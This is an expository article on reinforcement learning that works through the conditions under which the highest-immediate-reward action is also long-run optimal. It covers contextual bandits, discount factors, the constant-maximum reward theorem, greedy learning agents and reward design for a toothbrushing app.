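# When the best immediate action is also the best long-run action: conditions on reward functions

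## Immediate reward, long-run return and a small example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that act repeatedly and receive a number, called the reward, after each action. The agent may be a program playing a board game, a robot crossing a room or a language model writing replies. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole run. Taking the largest immediate reward at every step is usually a poor way to do this. For example, a chess player who captures every piece on offer will eventually make a capture that allows checkmate.

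Under some reward functions, the action with the highest immediate reward is also the best action in the long run. An agent that considers only the next reward then makes the same choices as a perfect planner. Which reward functions have this property, and how much it depends on the environment, can be determined mathematically.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. At each step the agent sees the current state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. This is called the Markov property, and it means the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

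If the reward depends on the next state, the immediate reward r(s,a) is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise has an immediate reward of 3.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

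G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes two roles for it. It keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite when the task never ends, if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also puts more weight on early rewards, so an agent prefers the shorter of two routes to the same reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step.

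Many tasks end, and these are usually modeled with an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero. The same formula then covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever.

The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected return obtainable from state s. The optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards, so V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) in that state. The optimal advantage A*(s,a) is Q*(s,a) − V*(s), which is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains it as a measure of how much an action reduces the expected return relative to following an optimal policy.

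An optimal policy achieves V*(s) from every state at once. Every process with finitely many states and actions has at least one such policy, though one might expect the best plans from different states to conflict.

### What a myopic choice leaves out

A return is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Applied to optimal behaviour, that gives the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

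Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V*(s′)]

Here E is the average over next states. The term γE[V*(s′)] is the continuation value, the part of the action's value that comes from the state it leaves the agent in.

A myopic choice picks an action with the highest r(s,a) in each state. It differs from the optimal choice only in ignoring the continuation value, so it can be suboptimal only where continuation values differ between actions. If action a has a higher immediate reward than action b, then b is better in the long run only if its continuation value exceeds a's by more than the difference in immediate reward.

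Ignoring the term saves the agent most of the computation. To rank actions by r(s,a), an agent needs only the rewards in its current state. To rank them by Q*(s,a), it also needs V* at every state it might reach next, which depends on the states after those, and so on. Value iteration, a standard method, starts from a guess at V* and updates it in repeated sweeps through all the states. According to Murphy, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a thousandfold reduction takes 66 sweeps, which is easy for a toy problem but infeasible if there are more states than a computer can list.

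### A two-state example

The following problem is small enough to solve by hand. In state 1, the agent can "take", which gives a reward of 2 and ends the task, or "wait", which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state 2. In state 2, it can "collect", which gives a reward of 5, or "leave", which gives a reward of 1, and both actions end the task. The discount factor is 0.9.

We solve the example backwards. Nothing follows state 2, so the action values there equal the rewards, and V*(2) = 5. In state 1, taking is worth 2, while waiting is worth 0 now plus 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 later, so V*(1) = 4.5.

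| State | Action | Immediate reward r | Continuation value | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2.5 |
| 1 | wait | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | collect | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | leave | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |

The myopic agent takes the reward of 2 and never reaches the reward of 5. If it had started in state 2, it would have collected the 5. Its choice there is optimal because both actions end the task, leaving no continuation value to ignore.

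The myopic choice fails in state 1 because of the transitions as much as the rewards. Suppose that waiting reaches state 2 only with probability p, and otherwise ends the task with no reward. Waiting is then worth 4.5p, so when p is below 4/9, taking is better and the myopic choice is correct, even though the rewards have not changed. A condition that guarantees agreement between the immediate and long-run choices must therefore either constrain the rewards so tightly that the transitions don't matter, or refer to the transitions explicitly.

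### The exact question, and two weaker ones

Stated exactly, the question is when

argmaxₐ r(s,a) = argmaxₐ Q*(s,a) for every state s,

where argmaxₐ means the set of actions that reach the maximum. It has to be a set because several actions may tie. When the two sets are equal everywhere, a myopic agent acts optimally however it breaks ties, and an optimal agent never picks an action that a myopic one would reject. Knox and colleagues pose the matter in much the same way, with the optimal policies on one side and the reward-maximising actions on the other.

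Requiring only that *some* myopic action be optimal in each state is a much weaker condition, as a small grid from Murphy shows. Five cells stand in a column, and the top and bottom cells end the task. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. From the middle cell, moving up and moving down both give no immediate reward, so both are myopic choices. But with γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up only 0.729. A myopic agent that breaks ties downwards is optimal in every cell, while one that breaks them upwards goes from the middle cell out at the top and earns nothing. When most rewards are zero, as in a game that rewards only winning, nearly every choice is a tie of this kind, so we learn almost nothing from knowing that some myopic policy is optimal.

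The sets can also differ without any loss to the myopic agent. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 in the two-state example makes waiting worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, the same as taking. Both actions are then optimal in state 1, but only taking is myopic, so the myopic agent overlooks an equally good alternative.

The other weaker question is whether myopic choice is *nearly* optimal. If γ is again 0.9 but the reward for "collect" is 2.25 instead of 5, waiting is worth 2.025. Taking is still a mistake, but it loses only 0.025, a little over 1% of the value of waiting. With the original reward, the same mistake loses 2.5 out of 4.5, more than half. Testing whether the sets are equal does not distinguish these cases, because the sets differ in both. For someone who only wants decent performance, the size of the loss may matter more than whether the sets match, although even small losses can add up over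 a long task.

### Testing a fixed problem

When all the states, transitions and rewards are to hand, there is a direct way to find out whether a myopic policy is optimal, and it does not require V*. First fix a myopic policy, including how it breaks ties, and compute its value V, the expected return from each state when the agent follows that policy throughout. This takes one linear equation per state: V(s) equals the immediate reward of the policy's action plus γ times the expected V of the next state. Then check, for every state and every action, whether

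r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] ≤ V(s).

The left side is what the agent would get by taking a once in s and then following the myopic policy. The myopic policy is optimal exactly when no such single deviation does better.

If some deviation beats V(s), then V(s) was not the highest return available and the policy was not optimal. The converse is more surprising. If the policy is not optimal, then changing a single action must improve on V(s) in at least one state. An optimal plan might differ from the myopic one in dozens of places, and one could imagine that each change is a loss alone but all of them together are a gain.

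To see why that can't happen, suppose that no single deviation from the myopic policy increases the value. Take any other policy and let the agent follow it for n steps before returning to the myopic policy. The last of those n steps is a single deviation followed by myopic behaviour, so replacing it with the myopic choice doesn't lower the value. The step before it is now the last deviation and can be replaced for the same reason. After n replacements the agent follows the myopic policy throughout and the value has never fallen, so following the other policy for n steps gives a value no higher than V. Rewards after step n have a weight of at most γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so following the other policy forever can't give a higher value either.

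Murphy arrives at the same fact through policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to the actions that look best under that evaluation. The policy is optimal when switching no longer changes it.

In the two-state example, the myopic policy takes in state 1 and collects in state 2, so V(1) = 2 and V(2) = 5. The policy passes the check in state 2, because leaving would yield only 1, less than 5. It fails in state 1, because waiting once and then collecting would yield 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, more than 2. The failed check also shows which state and action are responsible.

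The proof relies on γⁿ shrinking, so with γ = 1 it needs some other guarantee that the task ends. Without one, the test can pass a policy that isn't optimal. Suppose that in some state "stay" gives reward 0 and changes nothing, while "go" also gives reward 0 but leads to an unavoidable penalty of 1. Both actions are myopic. The policy that chooses "go" has value −1, and staying for one step before going also gives −1, so no single deviation helps. But staying forever has value 0. With any γ strictly between 0 and 1, each step of delay makes the discounted penalty smaller, so the test detects the improvement.

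A slightly stricter version of the test determines whether the set of myopic actions is the same as the set of long-run optimal actions. Every myopic action must give equality in the check, and every other action must fall strictly short. On the five-cell grid, for example, the downward-moving policy is optimal because no deviation beats it. The sets still differ, because moving up from the middle cell is a myopic action that falls short of equality.

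The test is precise but has limited uses. It requires the full table of transitions, which is unavailable for most real tasks, and it gives a result for one problem without identifying the feature of the reward responsible for it. It is much more useful to have a condition that someone can recognise in a reward function, or build into one, without first solving the problem.

### Three things called myopic

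So far "myopic" has described the rule of choosing the action with the highest immediate reward. Researchers also use the word for a training objective that credits each action only with its immediate reward, which amounts to setting γ to 0. The best policy under this objective follows the myopic rule, although training may not reach that policy.

People can adopt this objective without fully intending to. Knox and colleagues point out that developers of conversational language models have taken reward functions learned for a sequence of turns and used them in a bandit setting, which treats each prompt as a separate problem and assumes the reply has no effect on later prompts. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor to 0.

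The remaining sense concerns how a trained system thinks. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI safety, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and holds that the training might produce the cognition but is not sufficient for it. This claim rests on a distinction between reward, which the training environment gives out, and utility, which the system is internally trying to maximise and which may differ from the reward.

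The essay's toy case is a button that gives a reward of +1 in the current episode (one complete run of the task) and −10 in the next. Training that counts only the current episode favours pressing it. A reward-maximising system will refrain if it gives the next episode more than a tenth of the weight of the current one. Refraining doesn't prove that a system is thinking ahead, because a short-sighted agent could also have the goal of not pressing the button. The essay says it is unclear what myopic cognition is.

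Conditions on rewards and transitions determine which actions a myopic rule selects and whether the best policy under a myopic objective is also the best in the long run. They do not determine how a trained system reasons its way to those actions, since a system whose behaviour satisfies every such condition could still be planning many steps ahead.

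## Discount factor zero and the contextual bandit

With γ = 0, the continuation value drops out of the Bellman equation and Q*(s,a) equals r(s,a). Myopic choice is then optimal in every environment and under every reward function, but only because "optimal" now means "highest immediate reward". In the two-state example, an agent trained this way still misses the reward of 5, so setting γ = 0 doesn't help anyone who wants the larger total.

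In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a context, acts and receives a reward, and its action does not affect later contexts. Modeling a problem this way, unlike setting the discount factor to zero, makes an assumption about the world that may be false. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) draws each model as a causal diagram, with an arrow from the action to the next state in a Markov decision process but not in a bandit. If actions really don't affect later contexts, a myopic agent loses nothing under the original objective, whatever the discount factor.

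People easily confuse the two moves because both lead to the same algorithm, which estimates immediate rewards and picks the highest. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes designers who knew the difference while building an app that sends messages to encourage toothbrushing. They expected a message on one day to affect how receptive the user is on the next, but chose a bandit algorithm anyway because 140 noisy decision times per user are too few to learn how users change. They interpreted this choice as an extreme form of regularisation (simplifying a model so that it doesn't fit noise), in which the discount factor is zero.

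Setting γ to 0 can be sensible even for someone who cares about the long run. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains that planning further ahead enlarges the set of policies an algorithm must search, so with little data a shorter horizon often gives better results. But setting γ to 0 helps only if errors in estimating future rewards would do more harm than ignoring those rewards.

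### Why a bandit loses nothing

Suppose that in each state s, the probabilities of the next states are the same for every action. The continuation value γE[V*(s′)] is then a single number c(s), and

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s).

Adding the same number to every action's reward doesn't change which action has the highest total, so the myopic set and the optimal set are equal. The proof holds for any rewards and any γ, as long as the optimal values are finite.

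No weaker condition on the transitions is enough to cover every reward function, because whenever γ is above 0 and actions influence the next state, some reward function makes the myopic choice wrong. Suppose that in some state s, action a leads to a state x more often than action b does. Give each action an immediate reward of −γ times its probability of leading to x, and add 1 if the agent is already in x. Every action is then optimal, because a higher chance of reaching x is exactly offset by a lower immediate reward. Next, subtract a small amount from the reward of every action in s except a. Action a becomes the only optimal action in s, but if the amount is small enough, b still has a higher immediate reward, so a myopic agent would not choose a.

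Textbook definitions of the contextual bandit assume more than the proof needs. Murphy's requires each context to be independent of both the previous context and the action. Zanette and Brunskill (2018), in *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs*, assume that contexts come from a fixed distribution. The proof also allows contexts that follow their own Markov chain, such as weather in which rain tends to follow rain. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) studies such contexts, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes no assumption about how contexts evolve.

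Zanette and Brunskill show that if contexts are independent and rewards are between 0 and 1, the values of the best and worst contexts differ by at most 1, because the current context affects only the current reward. If contexts can last forever, the difference can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The myopic choice is optimal in both cases because the agent can't influence which contexts it gets.

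### When actions matter but their futures are worth the same

For a particular reward function and a particular γ, the myopic action is still optimal when the transitions depend on the action, as long as E[V*(s′)] does not. Suppose that in state A, one action gives a reward of 1 and leads to B, while the other gives 0.5 and leads to C. State B gives a reward of 3 and ends the task. State C gives 1 and leads to a final state that gives 4. With γ = 0.5, C is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as B, so the action with the higher immediate reward, which leads to B, is optimal.

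This equality can easily fail. With γ = 0.9, C is worth 4.6, so going to C is worth 4.64 in total, while going to B is worth only 3.7.

The myopic choice can also be optimal when the continuation values are not exactly equal. With γ = 0.6, they are 1.8 for B and 2.04 for C. This difference of 0.24 is smaller than B's lead of 0.5 in immediate reward, so the myopic choice remains optimal. Checking either condition requires V*, which a myopic agent never computes. Equal continuation values are therefore useful mainly when a recognisable feature of the problem guarantees them.

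### How the best action changes with γ

In the two-state example, taking is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5γ, so taking is optimal when γ is below 0.4 and waiting is optimal when γ is above 0.4.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar problem that never ends. The agent has a choice in only one state, where going left gives a reward of +1 immediately and going right gives +2 after five time steps. If both routes take equally long to return to that state, the agent makes the same comparison each time, and going right is better when 2γ⁵ exceeds 1, or when γ is above about 0.871. If "after five time steps" means that the +2 is the fifth reward, it is discounted only four times and the threshold is about 0.841.

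On either reading, an agent with γ = 0.8 goes left forever and collects half the available reward. Naik and colleagues point out that for common algorithms, which act greedily on discounted values, changing γ changes the problem they solve. This matters because engineers often tune γ until training works well.

The myopic action can be optimal for small and large γ but not for values in between, so there needn't be a single threshold. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait for a reward of 5 at the next step and an unavoidable penalty of 6 at the step after. Waiting is worth 5γ − 6γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is between 1/3 and 1/2. Below that range, the agent discounts the 5 too heavily to wait, and above it, the penalty makes waiting worth less than 1. Showing that the myopic action is wrong for a moderate γ therefore doesn't prove that it is wrong for a γ near 1.

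In any finite problem, the optimal choices stop changing once γ is close enough to 1. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, call this threshold the Blackwell discount factor. One of their examples compares a policy that always succeeds but takes three or four steps with a policy that takes two steps and succeeds with probability p. If p is 0.8 and three and four steps are equally likely, the reliable policy is better only when γ is above about 0.86. Naik and colleagues caution that the critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which a designer usually doesn't know in advance.

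### A bandit algorithm with a price for the future

A designer who must use a bandit algorithm can change its reward instead. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this for the toothbrushing app Oralytics. The planned trial had about 72 users, each taking part for 70 days. Before each of two daily brushings, the algorithm decides whether to send a message. The outcome is the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, capped at 180.

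The team believed that a message could help the next brushing but not harm it, so a reward based on that brushing alone wouldn't discourage the algorithm from sending too many messages, which may annoy users or teach them to ignore the app. The problem also isn't formally a bandit, because the context includes a running average of the messages sent over the past week, which the algorithm's own decisions determine.

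Trella and colleagues therefore lower the reward for sending a message in two cases. They subtract 100 if the user has recently brushed well and received messages at more than about half of the decision times. They subtract another 100 if the user has received messages at more than about 80% of the decision times, however well they brushed.

The Bellman equation explains why this can work. A perfect planner sends a message when the immediate benefit exceeds the continuation value lost by sending it. The bandit algorithm sends one when the immediate benefit exceeds the cost. If the cost matched the lost continuation value in every state, the two would make the same choices. Trella and colleagues describe their cost as only a crude proxy. When both penalties apply, they total 200, which is more than the highest possible brushing score, so no message can be worth sending and the cost hardly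 resembles an estimate of future losses.

The team tested the design on simulated users, modelled on the brushing records of 13 people who had received no messages. After too many messages, these users lost 20%, 50% or all of their responsiveness, depending on the simulation. In every simulation, the algorithm with no cost term did worst, both for the average user and for the user at the 25th percentile. But the simulated users lost responsiveness under the same conditions that triggered the cost. The result therefore supports the method when designers have correctly guessed what annoys people, but it doesn't show whether this team guessed correctly.

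### Detecting a bandit from data

Often nobody knows whether actions affect later states. Zanette and Brunskill give the example of an engineer who can't tell whether product recommendations change what customers want later. Treating the problem as a bandit may rule out the best policy, while planning ahead when there is no need wastes data.

Researchers measure this waste by regret, the total reward an algorithm loses compared with an optimal policy. With S states, A actions and T steps, the best possible regret in a contextual bandit grows roughly as √(SAT). Zanette and Brunskill's algorithm, UBEV-S, divides its experience into episodes of H steps and allows for actions that affect states. Its general regret guarantee is about H times larger, H√(SAT). They proved that in a contextual bandit the main term of its regret falls to √(SAT), without requiring prior knowledge that the problem is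 a bandit.

UBEV-S keeps optimistic estimates of each state's value and explores more where those estimates differ widely, without ever testing for bandit structure. In a bandit, a mistake lowers only the current reward and can't lead to a run of bad states, so states differ little in value. As the estimates approach the true values, uncertainty about the transitions matters less.

The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest, because it includes other terms that grow when some contexts are rare. With ten equally likely contexts, two actions and episodes of ten steps, the bandit guarantee becomes better than the general one only after about 11 million steps, ignoring the constants and logarithms in both formulas. A year later, Zanette and Brunskill presented an improved algorithm, EULER, in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019).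 According to Zhang and colleagues, its guarantees are optimal in both settings.

Zhang and colleagues test for the structure directly. Their null hypothesis is that, in every state, all actions give the same next-state probabilities. This is the condition in the proof above, and it allows contexts to follow a Markov chain. The designer supplies a prior probability for the null hypothesis, a bandit algorithm and a planning algorithm. At the start of each episode, the method picks the bandit algorithm with probability equal to the current probability of the null hypothesis, and otherwise picks the planning algorithm. It then updates that probability with the new data.

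The simulations used a river with six states, where the agent must swim against the current for several steps to reach a large reward. A bandit algorithm does very badly on this problem. In a second version, the rewards are the same but the next state is random whatever the agent does, and the bandit algorithm does best. The combined method did nearly as well as the appropriate algorithm in each version, and it had lower regret than UBEV-S and EULER in the simulations.

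Designers need less data if they test only the variables that actions might affect. In an exercise app, for example, messages may affect a user's engagement but not the weather, so the test can leave out the weather.

The test checks for any effect on the next state, including effects that don't change its value. With enough data, it would reject the bandit hypothesis in the example with states B and C at γ = 0.5, even though myopic choice is optimal there. That mistake reduces efficiency somewhat. Failing to reject the hypothesis when myopic choice isn't optimal is worse, and it can happen if the recorded state leaves out something important. For example, if messages annoy users and the app doesn't record annoyance, the recorded states may look unaffected while users slowly give up on the app.

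### When the rewards are unknown

So far the agent has known r(s,a). An agent that must learn the rewards can fail by always choosing the action that looks best, even in a true bandit.

Suppose a problem has one context and two actions. The better action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, the other with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. The agent tries each action once and from then on picks the one with the higher average reward. With probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the better action gives 0 on its trial and the worse one gives 1. The worse action's average can never fall to 0, so the agent never tries the better one again and loses 0.3 per step on average.

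The proof for bandits doesn't apply to an agent that is learning, because the agent's state includes its past observations, and its actions determine which observations it gets. An action with a lower expected reward may have a higher continuation value because of what the agent learns from it.

Mansourifard, Javidi and Krishnamachari (2017), in *Percentile Policies for Tracking of Markovian Random Processes*, study a problem in which the agent repeatedly guesses a level of demand and is penalized according to the size of its error. The guess doesn't affect demand, only what the agent learns about it. A guess above the true level reveals that level exactly, while any other guess reveals only that demand is at least as high as the guess. This information helps with later guesses if demand follows a Markov chain, but not if demand is independent from one step to the next, in which case the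 myopic guess is optimal.

In their worked example, demand is 0, 1 or 2, and each unit of error costs 1. Suppose the agent has two guesses left. It last saw demand three steps ago, when it was 0, and has learned nothing since. Guessing 0 now has an expected cost of 0.564 and guessing 1 has an expected cost of 0.676, so the myopic guess is 0. But by guessing 1, the agent learns whether demand is 0, which improves the final guess. The expected total cost is about 0.99 if the agent guesses 1 first and 1.21 if it guesses 0 first. The myopic choice is optimal for the last guess, when information has no further use.

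Researchers call a learning agent "greedy", or say it uses "pure exploitation", when it always chooses what currently looks best. Such an agent can still plan ahead. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves guarantees for agents that plan ahead but never explore on purpose, in problems where part of the state evolves independently of their actions. In a bandit, the only reason to plan ahead is to learn, so a greedy agent is a myopic agent that uses estimated rewards.

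Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, determined exactly when such an agent succeeds in problems with a known, finite list of possible reward functions. The agent starts with warm-up data, finds the reward function on the list that best fits everything it has seen, and picks the best action under that function. It succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that its average regret per step shrinks to zero.

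The condition for success, called self-identifiability, is that learning the true expected reward of any suboptimal action is enough to show that the action is suboptimal. Suppose an agent knows that the expected rewards of two actions add up to 1. If it learns that one is worth 0.4, it can work out that the other is worth 0.6, so it can't settle on the wrong one.

If the condition fails, the list contains a decoy, which is a false reward function that makes a suboptimal action look best but gives that action's correct average reward. Suppose action 1 is worth 0.5, and action 2 is worth either 0.3 or 0.8. If action 2 is really worth 0.8, the function that assigns it 0.3 is a decoy. An agent that acts on the decoy chooses action 1 and receives 0.5 on average, as the decoy predicts, so its rewards never correct the mistake. With one warm-up sample per action and the noise Slivkins and colleagues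 assume (a normal distribution with variance 1), the agent gets stuck on action 1 about 40% of the time. If action 2 is really worth 0.3, there is no decoy and the greedy agent succeeds.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy agent's chance of getting stuck is positive whenever a decoy exists, though it may be very small. They also show that without a decoy, any algorithm that stops choosing actions once they are known to be inferior succeeds too, so the greedy agent does well only on problems where learning is easy.

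The greedy agent succeeds if rewards are a linear function of the context's features and the contexts are diverse enough, because what it learns in one context carries over to others. But if the agent can assume only that similar contexts and actions have similar rewards, it fails in almost every instance.

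## Rewards whose maximum is the same in every state

A reward function meets the constant-maximum condition if the highest immediate reward available is the same in every state. These are the reward functions that make every continuation value equal, whatever the transitions are. We can check the condition from the rewards in each state, without knowing where the actions lead.

Suppose a driver pays a fine for each traffic violation and otherwise receives nothing. If every situation has a legal move, the highest available reward is always 0, and the driver can avoid fines forever by picking any legal move without considering where it leads. But if some situations offer only illegal moves, such as being in a turning lane when the only open road is straight ahead, the highest reward there is negative, and the driver can benefit from planning ahead to avoid those situations.

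### The theorem for a maximum of zero

Knox and colleagues prove in four steps that if the highest immediate reward is 0 in every state, the myopic actions are exactly the optimal ones.

1. No immediate reward is above 0, so no policy has an expected return above 0. Therefore V*(s) ≤ 0 in every state.
2. Every state has an action with an immediate reward of 0. A policy that always picks such an action has an expected return of 0, so V*(s) ≥ 0.
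3. Together, these give V*(s) = 0 in every state.
4. The Bellman equation becomes Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[0] = r(s,a). The two functions are equal, so the same actions maximise both.

The transitions affect Q* only through the average of V* over next states, and an average of zeros is zero. The discount factor only multiplies that average, so it has no effect either, and the theorem also holds with γ = 1, even if the task never ends. The earlier problem with "stay" and "go", where a myopic policy could be suboptimal at γ = 1, doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because one of its states offered only a penalty and the highest reward there was below 0.

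Because γ drops out, changing it can't change which policies are optimal. This is not true of rewards in general. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent can either circle between two states, with a reward of −1 on the way out and γ on the way back, or end the task with a total reward of −2. For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, circling forever gives the highest discounted return. But each circuit loses 1 − γ before discounting, so the undiscounted return falls without limit. If the highest reward is 0 in every state, the same policies maximise both the discounted and undiscounted returns.

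The condition concerns expected rewards, so individual rewards can exceed 0. For example, an action that gains 9 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 1 has an expected immediate reward of 0. If rewards depend on the next state, changing the transitions can also change r(s,a), so we need to check the condition again.

### Policies that break ties

Knox and colleagues state the theorem with a small error. They describe the optimal policies as those that give an action positive probability if and only if it has the highest immediate reward. Read literally, this requires an optimal policy to use every tied action at least some of the time. If a state has two actions, both with a reward of 0, a policy that always picks the first has the best possible return, which is 0. The theorem as stated excludes this policy, which conflicts with the paper's own definition of an optimal policy. The version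 published at the AAAI conference in 2024 has the same "if and only if".

Correctly stated, a policy is optimal exactly when *every action it ever uses* is myopic. Its value is below 0 in any state where it sometimes uses an action with a negative reward, and 0 everywhere if it never uses one. The error doesn't invalidate the proof, which shows that the sets of maximising actions are equal.

### Constants other than zero

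In a task that never ends, the highest reward can be any constant c, provided that γ is below 1. To see this, subtract c from every reward. Every policy then loses c at each step, a total of

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

Subtracting the maximum reward c from every reward lowers the value of all policies by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The highest reward is now 0 in every state, and the theorem applies. In the original problem, V* is c/(1 − γ) everywhere, and the optimal advantage of an action is r(s,a) − c. For example, with c = 2 and γ = 0.9, every state has value 20. An action with a reward of 1.5 loses 0.5 compared with the best action, whichever state it leads to.

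The argument also works with γ = 1 if every run lasts the same fixed number of steps, because subtracting c from the reward at each step lowers every policy's total reward by the same amount.

If actions can end the task, however, the highest reward c can be the same in every state only if it is 0, because the absorbing state counts as a state and its reward is 0. Suppose an agent can "finish", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, or "continue", which gives 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. A myopic agent finishes and gets 1. With γ = 0.9, continuing forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

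A negative constant causes the opposite mistake. If continuing gives a reward of −1 per step and quitting gives −3 once, a myopic agent continues forever and gets a discounted total of −10 instead of −3. Many navigation tasks use a reward of −1 per step to encourage the agent to reach a goal quickly. All moves then have the same immediate reward, so a myopic agent has no reason to head for the goal.

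Yin and colleagues analyse how the value of ending a task affects the agent's choices. They let the terminal state pay a constant amount per step, so that reaching it is worth some chosen value V_T instead of 0. For deterministic tasks in which every other step pays the same reward r_C, they find a critical value of

V_T = r_C/(1 − γ).

An agent that maximises discounted return prefers longer runs if V_T is below the critical value and shorter runs if V_T is above it. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the critical value is 100.

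The constant-maximum condition explains where the preference reverses. At the critical value, the terminal state gives r_C per step, like every other state, so ending the task makes no difference. A designer can therefore keep a non-zero c by continuing to give it after the task ends. In the example with "finish" and "continue", this makes the terminal state worth 10. Finishing is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and continuing once is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9, so the myopic choice is correct.

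Subtracting the same constant from every reward does not change the optimal policies when the task never ends. Subtracting each state's own maximum makes any reward function satisfy the condition, but it can change the optimal policies. In the two-state example from the beginning, it would lower the rewards in state 1 by 2 and those in state 2 by 5. Taking would then give 0 and waiting −2, so the myopic agent's choice to take would be optimal, but only because the subtraction removed the reward for reaching state 2.

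### Why the maximum has to be constant

Knox and colleagues prove that a constant maximum is sufficient. It is also necessary if a reward function has to work for all transitions and all discount factors. This converse is derived below and does not come from their paper.

Suppose that there are finitely many states, each with at least two actions, and that the highest reward is not the same in every state. Then for some transition function and some γ below 1, the myopic actions differ from the optimal ones.

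To prove this, let M(s) be the highest immediate reward in state s. Call the state where M is lowest "low" and the state where it is highest "high". Let a be a myopic action in low, and let b be another action there. Choose the transitions so that b takes the agent from low to high, every other action in low, including a, keeps the agent in low, and the agent can never leave high.

If a were optimal in low, it would be optimal again each time the agent found itself there, so staying forever would be optimal. Compare this with moving to high. Let g = M(low) − r(low,b), the lead that a has over b in immediate reward, and let D = M(high) − M(low). Moving costs g on the first step but gains D on every later step. The later gains are worth γD/(1 − γ) in total, so moving is better when

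γD/(1 − γ) > g, or equivalently γ > g/(g + D).

Since D is positive, g/(g + D) is less than 1, so we can choose a discount factor between it and 1. For that discount factor, a is myopic but not optimal, which completes the proof.

For example, suppose a gives a reward of 1, b gives 0, and high gives 3. The threshold for γ is then 1/3. With γ = 0.5, staying forever is worth 2 and moving is worth 3.

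The proof requires at least two actions because an agent with only one can't make a wrong choice. We must also be able to choose the transitions. In a particular environment, the best immediate action can still be the best long-run action even if the maximum reward varies between states, as in the two-state example when waiting rarely leads to state 2.

If the maximum reward is the same in every state, the myopic choice is optimal for all transitions, and no weaker condition on the rewards guarantees this for every γ. This result mirrors the one for contextual bandits, but constrains the rewards instead of the transitions.

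### How much the maximum can vary

For a fixed γ, the maximum doesn't have to be exactly constant. The calculation in the converse suggests how much it can vary, and the following bound, also derived here, confirms it.

No policy can earn more than max M, the largest of the state maxima, at any step. A myopic policy earns at least min M, the smallest of them, at every step. The optimal value of every state therefore lies between min M/(1 − γ) and max M/(1 − γ), so the continuation values of two actions can differ by at most

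γ(max M − min M)/(1 − γ).

Let M(s) be the largest immediate reward available in state s, and let D = max M − min M. Suppose one action in each state leads every other action in immediate reward by at least g > 0. The myopic choice is then optimal if g > γD/(1 − γ), or equivalently if γ < g/(g + D). When D is 0, any positive lead is enough, which agrees with the theorem.

In the two-state example, the maxima are 2 in state 1, 5 in state 2 and 0 in the absorbing state, so D = 5. In state 1, taking earns 2 more than waiting, so the myopic choice there is guaranteed to be optimal when γ is below 2/7, or about 0.29. The true threshold is 0.4. The bound is valid but loose because it allows for a reward of 5 at every later step, while the agent can collect it only once. If we know that at most one step remains after the current one, we can replace γ/(1 − γ) with γ. The requirement becomes 2 > 5γ,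 which gives the true threshold of 0.4.

Without information of this kind, we can't improve the bound much. The construction in the converse makes the myopic choice wrong in the lowest state when γ exceeds g/(g + D). For a state whose maximum lies between the lowest and the highest, we get the same threshold by letting the myopic action lead permanently to the lowest state and the other action to the highest. A better general bound could exist only for the state with the highest maximum.

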